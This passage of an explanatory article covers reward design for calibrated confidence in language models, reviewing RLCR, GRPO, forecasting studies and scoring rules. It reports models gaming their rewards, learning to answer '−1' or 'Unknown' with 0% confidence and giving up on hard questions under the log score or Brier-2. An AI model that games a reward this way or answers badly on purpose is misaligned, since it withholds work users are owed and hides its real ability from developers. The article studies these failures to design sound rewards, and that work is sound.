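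Leonard Savage showed in *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971) that every proper rule has this property, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery generalized the result in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007). An honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against p with higher scores better, forms a convex curve, which bends upward. The average of two points on such a curve lies above the curve between them, so information that splits one probability into two raises the expected score.

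The same curve shows why honesty gives the highest expected score. A forecaster who believes p but states q has an expected score equal to the height, at p, of the tangent to the curve at q. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at q, so misreporting lowers the expected score by the gap between them at p. For the Brier score, this gap is (q − p)².

### Paying for boldness

A developer who thinks that a model hedges might add a bonus for extreme numbers. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score plus b|q − 0.5|, so that each step away from 50% earns a little more. The expected reward becomes

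−p(1 − p) − (q − p)² + b|q − 0.5|

Above 50%, the model gains by raising q until the growing penalty offsets the bonus, at q = p + b/2. Below 50%, its best report is p − b/2. With b = 0.2, every forecast moves ten percentage points further from 50%. If the evidence supports exactly 50%, the model's best report is 40% or 60%, either of which scores −0.24, compared with −0.25 for an honest 50%.

A model trained to this optimum would never state a number strictly between 40% and 60%, and it would state 100% whenever the honest number was 90% or higher. A model that started out hedging would improve until it reached the honest number, then overshoot it. The bonus isn't needed to reach the honest number, because the Brier score alone penalizes hedging, and it penalizes larger hedges more heavily.

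### When the model also chooses the answer

A forecaster can't choose whether an event happens, so the Brier score is a safe reward for event probabilities. But when a model states its confidence in its own answer, it also controls the answer. If the reward depends only on the accuracy of the stated confidence, the model can give a useless answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average.

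Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding the Brier score to the ordinary reward for a correct answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (q − y)²

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
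| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the first term averages p and the second subtracts an average of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Since p − p(1 − p) = p², the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when the model states q = p, which earns it p². Because p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Even a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average, while a useless answer earns nothing.

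However, this reward gives the model less incentive than RLVR to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to this reward, compared with 0.10 under RLVR. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17 to this reward.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence. For comparison, they trained the same base model with ordinary RLVR and fitted a separate classifier to predict when that model was right. They then tested them all on HotpotQA questions with the key paragraphs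 in place and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Separation is again the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | Separation | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
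| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR model gave nearly every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its calibration error of 0.37 equals its share of wrong answers, as it would if the model had given every answer 100%. The RLCR model used the whole scale and was almost as accurate.

Most of the gain came from lowering confidence to the right level. The Brier score on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 with RLVR to 0.21 with RLCR, but a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% would have scored about 0.235. Only the remaining 0.025 or so came from assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The formula penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally, so it should also move a hedging model's probabilities away from 50%. The experiment doesn't show how well it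 would do so, because training began with a badly overconfident model.

On the other tasks, the RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.21, about half the base model's but still large, and it remained overconfident. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question in repeated runs, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. Calibration also varied between datasets, which the averages don't show. On common-sense questions, where every model was right about 90% of the time, the RLVR model looked well calibrated only because it always stated high confidence.

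The researchers tested whether the improvement in calibration came from the reward or from the written analysis of doubts, and most of it evidently came from the reward. Asking the RLVR model to write such an analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of the RLCR model's replies raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

Results varied with the model and the subject. When training started from OLMo-2-7B, calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, the difference was smaller, at 0.23 for RLCR and 0.36 for RLVR. In models trained on mathematics problems, the error on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with RLVR, and accuracy was almost the same.

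A model trained on 500 example analyses before RLCR was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. It often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently because of its mathematics training. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

### A useless answer with zero confidence

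RLCR's guarantee depends on the Brier score being bounded. Damani and colleagues show that when a reward of λ for a right answer is added to a proper scoring rule, the model keeps its incentive to answer well only if, at every honestly reported confidence p, the penalty for a right answer is at most λ larger than the penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. Under the log score, a model that honestly reports a low enough confidence would therefore score worse if its answer were right than if it were wrong.

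If the reward is 1 for a right answer plus the log score for confidence, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right gets 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average. It would do better by giving a useless answer with 0% confidence, which gets 0.

The researchers tested this on an artificial task in which each of five options had a hidden probability of coming up. The model saw between zero and five past draws, predicted the next one and stated its confidence. Trained with the Brier version, Qwen2.5-7B predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. Trained with the log version, it had perfect calibration but zero accuracy, because it learned to answer "−1", which was not one of the options, with 0% confidence on nearly every question.

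The prompt had made this strategy easy to find by telling the model it could answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. On HotpotQA, the log version did not collapse. It was right 59.5% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.07, both only slightly worse than with the Brier version. Its formula also rewarded giving up on HotpotQA questions with a low enough chance of success, but the model didn't learn to do so.

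The collapse also happened on HotpotQA when the researchers removed the reward for correctness and scored the whole reply on calibration. A model that had learned to answer well through RLVR began to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

### Rewards that a model can't game

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards have this flaw. They let the reward be any pair of smooth functions, f(c) for a right answer given with confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. They find three conditions the reward must meet for a model to earn the most by both answering as well as it can and stating its true confidence.

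- More confidence must never lower the reward for a right answer or raise the reward for a wrong one.
- The two rewards must change in a fixed proportion. At confidence c, a small increase in confidence must cost c/(1 − c) times as much after a wrong answer as it gains after a right one. At 80%, for example, it must cost four times as much.
- As confidence approaches zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

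The first two conditions make the rule proper, and the third removes the incentive to answer badly. RLCR's reward barely meets the third condition, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If developers double the weight on the Brier score, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one still earns 0. Tan and colleagues call this version Brier-2 and RLCR's own reward Brier-1. Under Brier-2, an honest model earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%, so it would earn more on such questions by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence. Under Log-1, which adds the log score to a reward of 1 for a right answer, the same strategy earns more when p is below about 65%.

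The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, with each reward on mathematics and reading questions, and reported accuracy by difficulty. In their version of modified HotpotQA, they removed two source paragraphs at random. The table shows four of their results.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
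| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 31.2% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Brier-2 | 31.9% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Log-1 | 27.5% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score at about a fifth of the weight | 31.4% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On modified HotpotQA, the model gave up mainly on hard questions. Training with Brier-2 cut its accuracy by more than half on the hard questions but by only about a sixth on the easy ones. Log-1, which has a higher threshold, reduced accuracy more at every difficulty level. The trained model would write "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Partial losses like these are easy to miss because overall accuracy can still rise during training while the model abandons the hardest questions.

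The formulas show when a model has an incentive to give up, but they are less reliable at predicting whether it will. On the hard BigMath problems, which the model solved about a third of the time, Brier-2 gave it an incentive to give up, yet accuracy hardly changed. On DeepMath the model gave up on every problem, including easy ones it would otherwise have solved more than half the time. Tan and colleagues do not settle when a model will learn to exploit the incentive.

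The log score is usable with a smaller weight. In these experiments the model could not state less than about 0.5% confidence, which limited the penalty for giving a right answer with low confidence. The researchers chose a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, to keep that penalty below the reward for a right answer. Accuracy then matched that of training on correctness alone. They note that limiting the range of confidence resembles a "truncated" log score that Shuford, Albert and Massengill proposed in 1966.

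An assistant should sometimes give up, for example when a wrong answer would spread a falsehood. Tan and colleagues show how to choose the threshold for giving up by subtracting one constant from the reward for right answers and another from the reward for wrong ones. The assistant's stated confidence remains honest above the threshold.

### Honest rules that lean one way

Every proper rule has the same best strategy, but the rules differ in how much they penalize departures from it. This matters because training never makes a model's confidence exactly right. Tan and colleagues arrange their rewards on a spectrum, from those that penalize overconfidence less than an equal amount of underconfidence to those that do the opposite.

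Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 70% earns the highest expected reward under all three rewards compared here, but they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Under RLCR's reward, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. The Brier-log hybrid, which favors caution, gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Under it, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.130, and stating 50% lowers it by 0.047. Overconfidence-4 penalizes underconfidence more, with a reduction of 0.018 for stating 90% and 0.024 for stating 50%.

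The trained models mostly followed this order. Those trained with the correctness reward alone were the most overconfident, those trained with an extreme version of the overconfident reward were slightly less so, and those trained with rewards toward the cautious end were less overconfident still. On BigMath, both RLCR's reward and the hybrid produced good calibration. The trend also appeared in Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma 4 E2B, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which often failed to write its answer in the required format.

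The hybrid reward meets all three conditions, but on DeepMath the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on easy problems fell from 53.1% to 33.1%. One possible reason is that the hybrid rewards small improvements on hard questions even less than RLCR does. When p is small, an honest model's average reward is only about p²/2.

A developer can't use this spectrum directly to make event forecasts bolder. A reward that favors higher numbers would push a forecast of 80% toward 90%, but it would also push a forecast of 10% toward 20%, which is closer to 50%. Event forecasts need a rule that treats yes and no alike but penalizes errors toward 50% differently from errors away from it. Two standard proper rules do this in opposite directions. The table shows the extra penalty when the evidence supports 90%. The spherical score, which Damani and colleagues list among the proper rules but did not test, divides the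 probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²).

| Rule | Model states 95% | Model states 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Log | 0.0207 | 0.0109 |
| Spherical | 0.0015 | 0.0019 |

The log score penalizes being five points too bold about twice as much as being five points too timid. A model that can't hit the right number exactly would therefore lose least by erring toward 50%, even though the log score penalizes timidity near certainty far more than the Brier score does. The spherical score slightly favors boldness instead, but unlike the bonus for extreme numbers, it still gives the honest probability the best score on average.

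### Scoring only the confidence

Developers can also close the loophole by fixing the answer before they score the confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B answer a trivia question, then trained it only on the confidence it stated next. The reward was the log score, with the extremes capped. No reward depended on how the model chose its answers, so training could not teach it to answer badly on purpose.

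On TriviaQA, the calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Separation rose from 0.586 to 0.859, whereas lowering every confidence number by the same amount would have left it unchanged. The untrained model mostly stated 8 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, while the trained one used the low end of the scale for answers likely to be wrong. The untrained model apparently had information about its own reliability that its stated numbers did not reflect, as Sarfati and colleagues found in a forecasting model.

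The researchers also ran PPO-M and PPO-C, the two remedies from Leng and colleagues, on TriviaQA. Their calibration errors were 0.326 and 0.361, and both methods separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. PPO-C's formula is not a proper scoring rule, which may partly explain the poor results.

The benefits of training on trivia transferred unevenly. On medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, it stayed about the same, going from 0.282 to 0.293, although separation improved from 0.543 to 0.639. The scale from 0 to 10 also has no value between 90% and 100%, so this version could not teach a model to distinguish 95% from 99%.

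*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar effect without reinforcement learning. When a model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a token probability to each number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the Brier penalty for each number, averages the penalties weighted by those token probabilities, and adjusts the model to lower the average. Ordinary fine-tuning would need a correct confidence to imitate for each question, which nobody has, but ConfTuner needs only a label for whether the answer was right.

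If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + v

where m is the mean of the numbers the model might write and v is their variance. The model does best by putting all its probability on the number closest to p. The variance term means that it also pays for inconsistency, so writing 50% half of the time and 90% the other half is worse than always writing 70%, even when 70% is right.

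Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors.

| Model | Average ECE before | After | Separation before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

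The same rule and data gave very different results for Llama and Qwen. On HotpotQA itself, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.480 to 0.041, while Qwen's fell only from 0.631 to 0.421. A proper rule determines which probability scores best, but it doesn't ensure that training reaches it. The researchers say that data quality, model design and the optimization process also matter.

Training on numbers also improved how the models express confidence in words. When Llama had to choose between "high", "medium" and "low" confidence, separation rose from 0.572 to 0.651. When the researchers asked it to express its uncertainty, it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain". They had GPT-4o turn these phrases into percentages, which had a calibration error of 0.148, compared with 0.191 before training. They also trained Llama to rate answers written by GPT-4o. Its ratings had an average calibration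 error of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers.

### Stating the price of a mistake

Often an assistant only has to decide whether to answer or say that it doesn't know, without stating a probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that most tests of language models reward guessing, because "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. They propose choosing a threshold t and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then scores above 0 on average only if p is above t. A wrong answer loses 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%.

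Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the scoring rule, so that the model can adjust to the penalty. They tested this with 4,326 factual questions on four frontier models from late 2025. They also tried a safeguard: having the model answer twice and decline if the two answers disagree. The table gives average scores when a mistake loses 1 point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

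| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models scored better when the prompt stated the rule, and they declined to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. When a mistake lost 3 or 9 points, every model without the safeguard averaged below zero, so it would have done better by never answering. Under ordinary accuracy scoring with no stated rule, the safeguard lowered every model's score, including Gemini's from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject a change that makes the model more reliable. The experiment tested prompts and scoring, not training.

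Training with a single threshold teaches a model only whether an answer's chance of being correct is above or below that threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the model gets no extra reward for distinguishing a 55% chance from a 95% chance. Tan and colleagues show that averaging the scheme over many thresholds solves this. Suppose the model states its confidence c before a threshold t is picked, and its answer counts only if c is above t. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average reward is exactly the Brier-log hybrid. If low thresholds are more likely, in proportion to 1 − t, the average is exactly RLCR's reward. RLCR therefore in effect trains a model for users with many different thresholds.

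For comparison, Damani and colleagues trained a model that earned 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. These rewards set a single threshold of 50%, above which answering scores better on average than declining. They then told the model to answer every HotpotQA question and state its confidence. It was right 62.1% of the time, the same as the RLCR model, but its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for the RLCR model.

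## Why can training on a good score still make a model too bold or too timid?

Under a proper scoring rule, the honest probability has the best expected score, but training may never lead a model to it. The result also depends on how the training algorithm compares the scores of the model's replies, which probabilities the model tries, and what questions it is trained on.

### How GRPO can reward overconfidence

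GRPO reinforces replies that score above their group's average. It divides each reply's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread. This keeps the adjustments similar in size from question to question, which makes training more stable. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the division also makes models overconfident when outcomes depend partly on chance.

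Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and the reward is the negative Brier score. Half of the replies in a group give 60% and the other half give 80%. We score every reply against the same outcome.

| | Event happens (60% of the time) | Event does not happen (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a 60% reply | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| Score of an 80% reply | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.28 |
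| 80% reply minus the group's average | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |

Without division by the spread of the scores, the 80% replies lose more when they are wrong than they gain when they are right, so training makes them less likely. But the heavy penalty for a confident miss also widens the spread, from 0.06 to 0.14, so dividing by it makes the gain and the loss the same size. Since the event happens more often than not, training then favors the 80% replies.

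By the same arithmetic, 90% beats 80%, and 99% beats 90%. A model that ends up giving 99% to a 60% event has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.99², or about 0.39. A forecast of 60% would score 0.24, and a forecast of 50% would score 0.25.

Real groups contain more than two different forecasts, so the division only partly evens out gains and losses. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that there is almost no distortion when a model's forecasts are spread evenly over the whole scale. Distortion appears once the forecasts gather on one side of 50%, and it grows as they move further from 50%, so overconfidence leads to more overconfidence.

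They first tested this on 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own hidden rate of "yes" answers, and the model was a table of adjustable settings that picked a probability from 1% to 99% for each category. GRPO pushed the prediction for every category to one end of the scale. They then trained Qwen3-4B on data from laboratory experiments to predict whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. For comparison, they used PPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). RLOO compares each reply's score with the average score of the other replies and does not divide by the spread of the scores.

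| Algorithm | ECE, artificial questions | Separation | ECE, gene experiments | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

All four algorithms put forecasts on the correct side of 50% about equally often, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

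GRPO's error in the gene experiment would probably have been smaller if training had stopped sooner. Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best validation score for the other three algorithms. For GRPO they used the same late checkpoint, although its validation score had begun to fall early in training. All of these runs used the log score as the reward. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the same distortion arises with the Brier score, but they did not train a model with it.

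### Forecasters trained on real outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem with real events in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They gave it news headlines from before the forecast date and used the negative Brier score as its reward.

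After ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. In one reply, the model wrote that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." When the researchers removed the division, the share fell to 7.9%, but some replies turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. They then added penalties for such text and trained on about 100,000 questions, most of them computer-generated, and the share was 13.1%. These shares show the effect of the division, but without the untrained model's share, we can't tell whether training as a whole made the forecasts bolder.

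Training clearly improved calibration. The table gives results on 1,265 later questions. ReMax is another algorithm that doesn't divide by the spread, and its results combine seven forecasts per question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
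| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The market price was only slightly better calibrated than the trained models but had a much better Brier score, so the models' remaining gap was mostly in resolution.

A later experiment varied only the scoring rule. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions with each of five proper scoring rules, using GRPO without the division. They tested it on another 965.

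| Reward | Brier score | ECE | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The Brier score gives equal weight to all users' thresholds for acting. Beta(2,8) favors low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) puts nearly all its weight near 50%, with less than a thousandth of it below 15%. Beta(8,8) is a proper scoring rule, but it imposes almost no penalty for confusing one small probability with another, such as giving 10% instead of 3%, and calibration barely improved.

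The other four rules gave similar results. The main comparison has only one training run per rule, so the small differences among the rules may be due to chance. Separation rose only a little, which suggests that the models mostly learned to use the probability scale better. An average gap of 0.110 between forecasts and frequencies adds at least 0.110², or 0.012, to the Brier score, and the best models improved that score by 0.021.

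The models' forecasts also moved toward the low end of the scale, so they became better calibrated and, for events the models thought unlikely, more extreme. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a model that searches for its own evidence. One pass through about 2,100 questions lowered its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. After training, the model scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 but about the same as always answering 50%.

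### A proper reward that made a model timid

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* gives an example of the opposite fault. It introduced OpenForecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained mainly on 52,000 questions that other models had written from news articles. The questions have no listed options. For one of them, the model has to name who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date and give its confidence in that name.

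The researchers first tried the same reward as RLCR. In about 40% of its replies, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence. That reward gives little incentive to guess on hard questions. For example, a name with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 more on average than "Unknown". The researchers then added a second point for each right answer, which raised the average reward for that guess to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still earned the highest average reward by stating its confidence honestly. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of replies, and accuracy rose while the original score got no worse.

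Rewarding accuracy alone led to overconfidence instead. On the RLCR score, the resulting model did worse than one that stated 0% confidence in everything.

With the combined reward, the model also became better calibrated on questions unrelated to forecasting, including factual and science questions. In the printed examples, it grew more cautious. Asked which country would face a new 25% American tariff by July 30, 2025, it was wrong at three successive checkpoints, but its confidence fell from 85% to 60% and then 30%. On a question about a storm in Australia, it first chose the right state with 85% confidence, then dropped to 60%, and finally switched to the wrong state. The researchers chose these examples to show how the reasoning changed, so the examples don't show how often caution was justified.

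### Numbers the model never tries

A model can learn only from the numbers it writes during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten replies per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong.

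This slows learning because the push toward a number is proportional to how often the model already writes it:

push toward a number = (how often the model writes it) × (its average score − the model's average score)

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model says 95% in 99 replies out of 100 and 60% in the other one. Saying 60% scores better by 0.12 on average under the Brier rule, but training's push toward it is only 0.0012. The push would be about 25 times as strong if the model said each number half the time, and zero if it never said 60%.

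When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its separation did not rise. The model shifted between a few confidence values it used often until its average confidence was about right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The researchers' remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. For each training question, they sampled 50 replies and gave each a target confidence halfway between the share of replies that were right and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 were right, each right reply got a target of 80% and each wrong one 30%, so the targets averaged 60%, the true success rate. They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of replies for each target value, training it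 on the reasoning in right replies only but on the confidence targets for all replies.

| Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | Separation | ECE, other subjects | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

On these test sets, RLCR improved separation even without CalibSFT, so the old habits limited learning but did not stop it. Fine-tuning alone worsened separation on unfamiliar subjects, and the model needed reinforcement learning to recover it. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. CalibSFT also reduced calibration error for the four other reinforcement learning methods tested.

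The same argument should apply to a model that hedges, though none of these experiments began with one. If the model nearly always says 55% or 60%, it will seldom try 95%, so it will learn to commit only slowly, even when trained on a perfect score.

Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting version, which would help preserve its old behavior. Turtel and colleagues left this penalty out when they compared scoring rules because it makes a model balance forecast quality against staying close to that behavior.

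### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

RLCR gives each reply a single reward, which affects every word in it. If a reply is right but its confidence is off, training can't reinforce the reasoning and correct the number separately. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that improving answers and correcting confidence conflict when a model is overconfident. Its right answers tend to be its more confident ones, so reinforcing them raises average confidence, but discouraging confident replies also discourages many right answers.

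Their proof covers only how a training step changes confidence. A model also becomes less overconfident when its accuracy rises and its confidence stays the same, so the conflict may be weaker than the proof implies.

The DCPO method rewards the reasoning and answer for being correct, and the confidence number for being close to a target. Each reward affects only its own part of the reply. The target combines whether the reply was correct with the share of correct answers in a group of replies to the same question. That share is a steadier measure of how hard the question is. DCPO penalizes the absolute difference between the confidence number and the target. This penalty would favor 0% or 100% if the target were a single result, but it favors 70% if the target is a group's success rate of 70%.

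The table averages results over five sets of competition and textbook-style mathematics problems.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate updates | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO with only the group's success rate as target | 60.5% | 0.209 |

Separating the updates evidently helped DCPO, since its calibration error doubled without the separation. The case against RLCR is weaker. Ma and colleagues emphasize a drop in accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8% on one small set of competition problems, but RLCR's average accuracy was less than one point below GRPO's. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* repeated the comparison with the same starting model and found no drop. RLCR answered 65.3% of mathematics questions correctly, compared with 64.7%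 for DCPO and 64.2% for a model trained only for correctness. On other subjects, RLCR and DCPO both had calibration errors above 0.3.

### Training directly on the score

Much of this trouble arises because the model has to write a number before anyone can score it. Some models, such as Jev, return a probability for every listed option without writing any text. If the right option is known, developers can calculate how a small change in each probability would affect the score and use that to adjust the model. They don't have to sample groups of replies, and no option goes untried. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for small models that make routine decisions for one organization, such as which office should handle a court document. According to the paper, the approach has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the score, without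 the noise that sampling adds.

The choice of scoring rule still affects how strongly training corrects a confident mistake. If a model gives 99% to the wrong side of a yes-or-no question, the log score pushes its log odds back about 50 times as hard as the Brier score does, because the Brier score is nearly flat in log odds near 0% and 100%. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) adds the two scores together to train a model that runs the same layers up to eight times before it answers.

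Their targets also go beyond right and wrong. When the text lacks the evidence needed to answer, the target is an equal probability for every option, which means 50% on a yes-or-no question. When several people labeled an item and disagreed, the target is the split of their votes. These targets teach the model to give 50% when that is justified, provided the labels for missing evidence are correct.

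On 10,027 decisions, many from sources it had not trained on, SanSi's calibration error still rose from 0.082 after three passes through its layers to 0.093 after eight, while its accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.0%. Most answers had settled by the fourth pass, but confidence kept rising. Every pass was trained with the same proper scoring rules, so the rules alone did not prevent this.

Direct training is harder to apply to a model that reasons in writing, because choosing words is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through. ConfTuner applies the method only to the final number, not to the reasoning.

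### What single outcomes teach

Even a perfect algorithm would learn slowly from real events, because each happens only once. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score only 0.01 better than a forecast of 60%. On three such questions in ten, the event doesn't happen and the 60% forecast scores better. It would take more than 300 such questions for the 70% forecast to be ahead by twice the standard error. Ma and colleagues can reduce this noise by sampling many answers to one mathematics problem, but an election provides only one outcome.

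*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) therefore argues for training on the prices of heavily traded prediction markets instead. If the market price implies 70%, a forecast of 70% always scores better than one of 60%. But prices can be biased, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes, and a model trained to match them will also learn their errors.

A model can also learn to give low probabilities out of habit if most of its training questions resolve no, and its score can make the habit look like judgment. In the 2026 comparison of scoring rules, only 27% of the training questions resolved yes. A model that knows nothing about the events can get a Brier score of about 0.20 on such questions by always answering 27%, but it would score about 0.30 if half the questions resolved yes. The trained models shifted toward low probabilities, and the test couldn't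 be used to measure how much of this was habit, because 28.5% of its questions resolved yes, almost the same share as in training. Part of the shift was probably a real correction, since FutureSearch found that untrained models expect too many events to happen.

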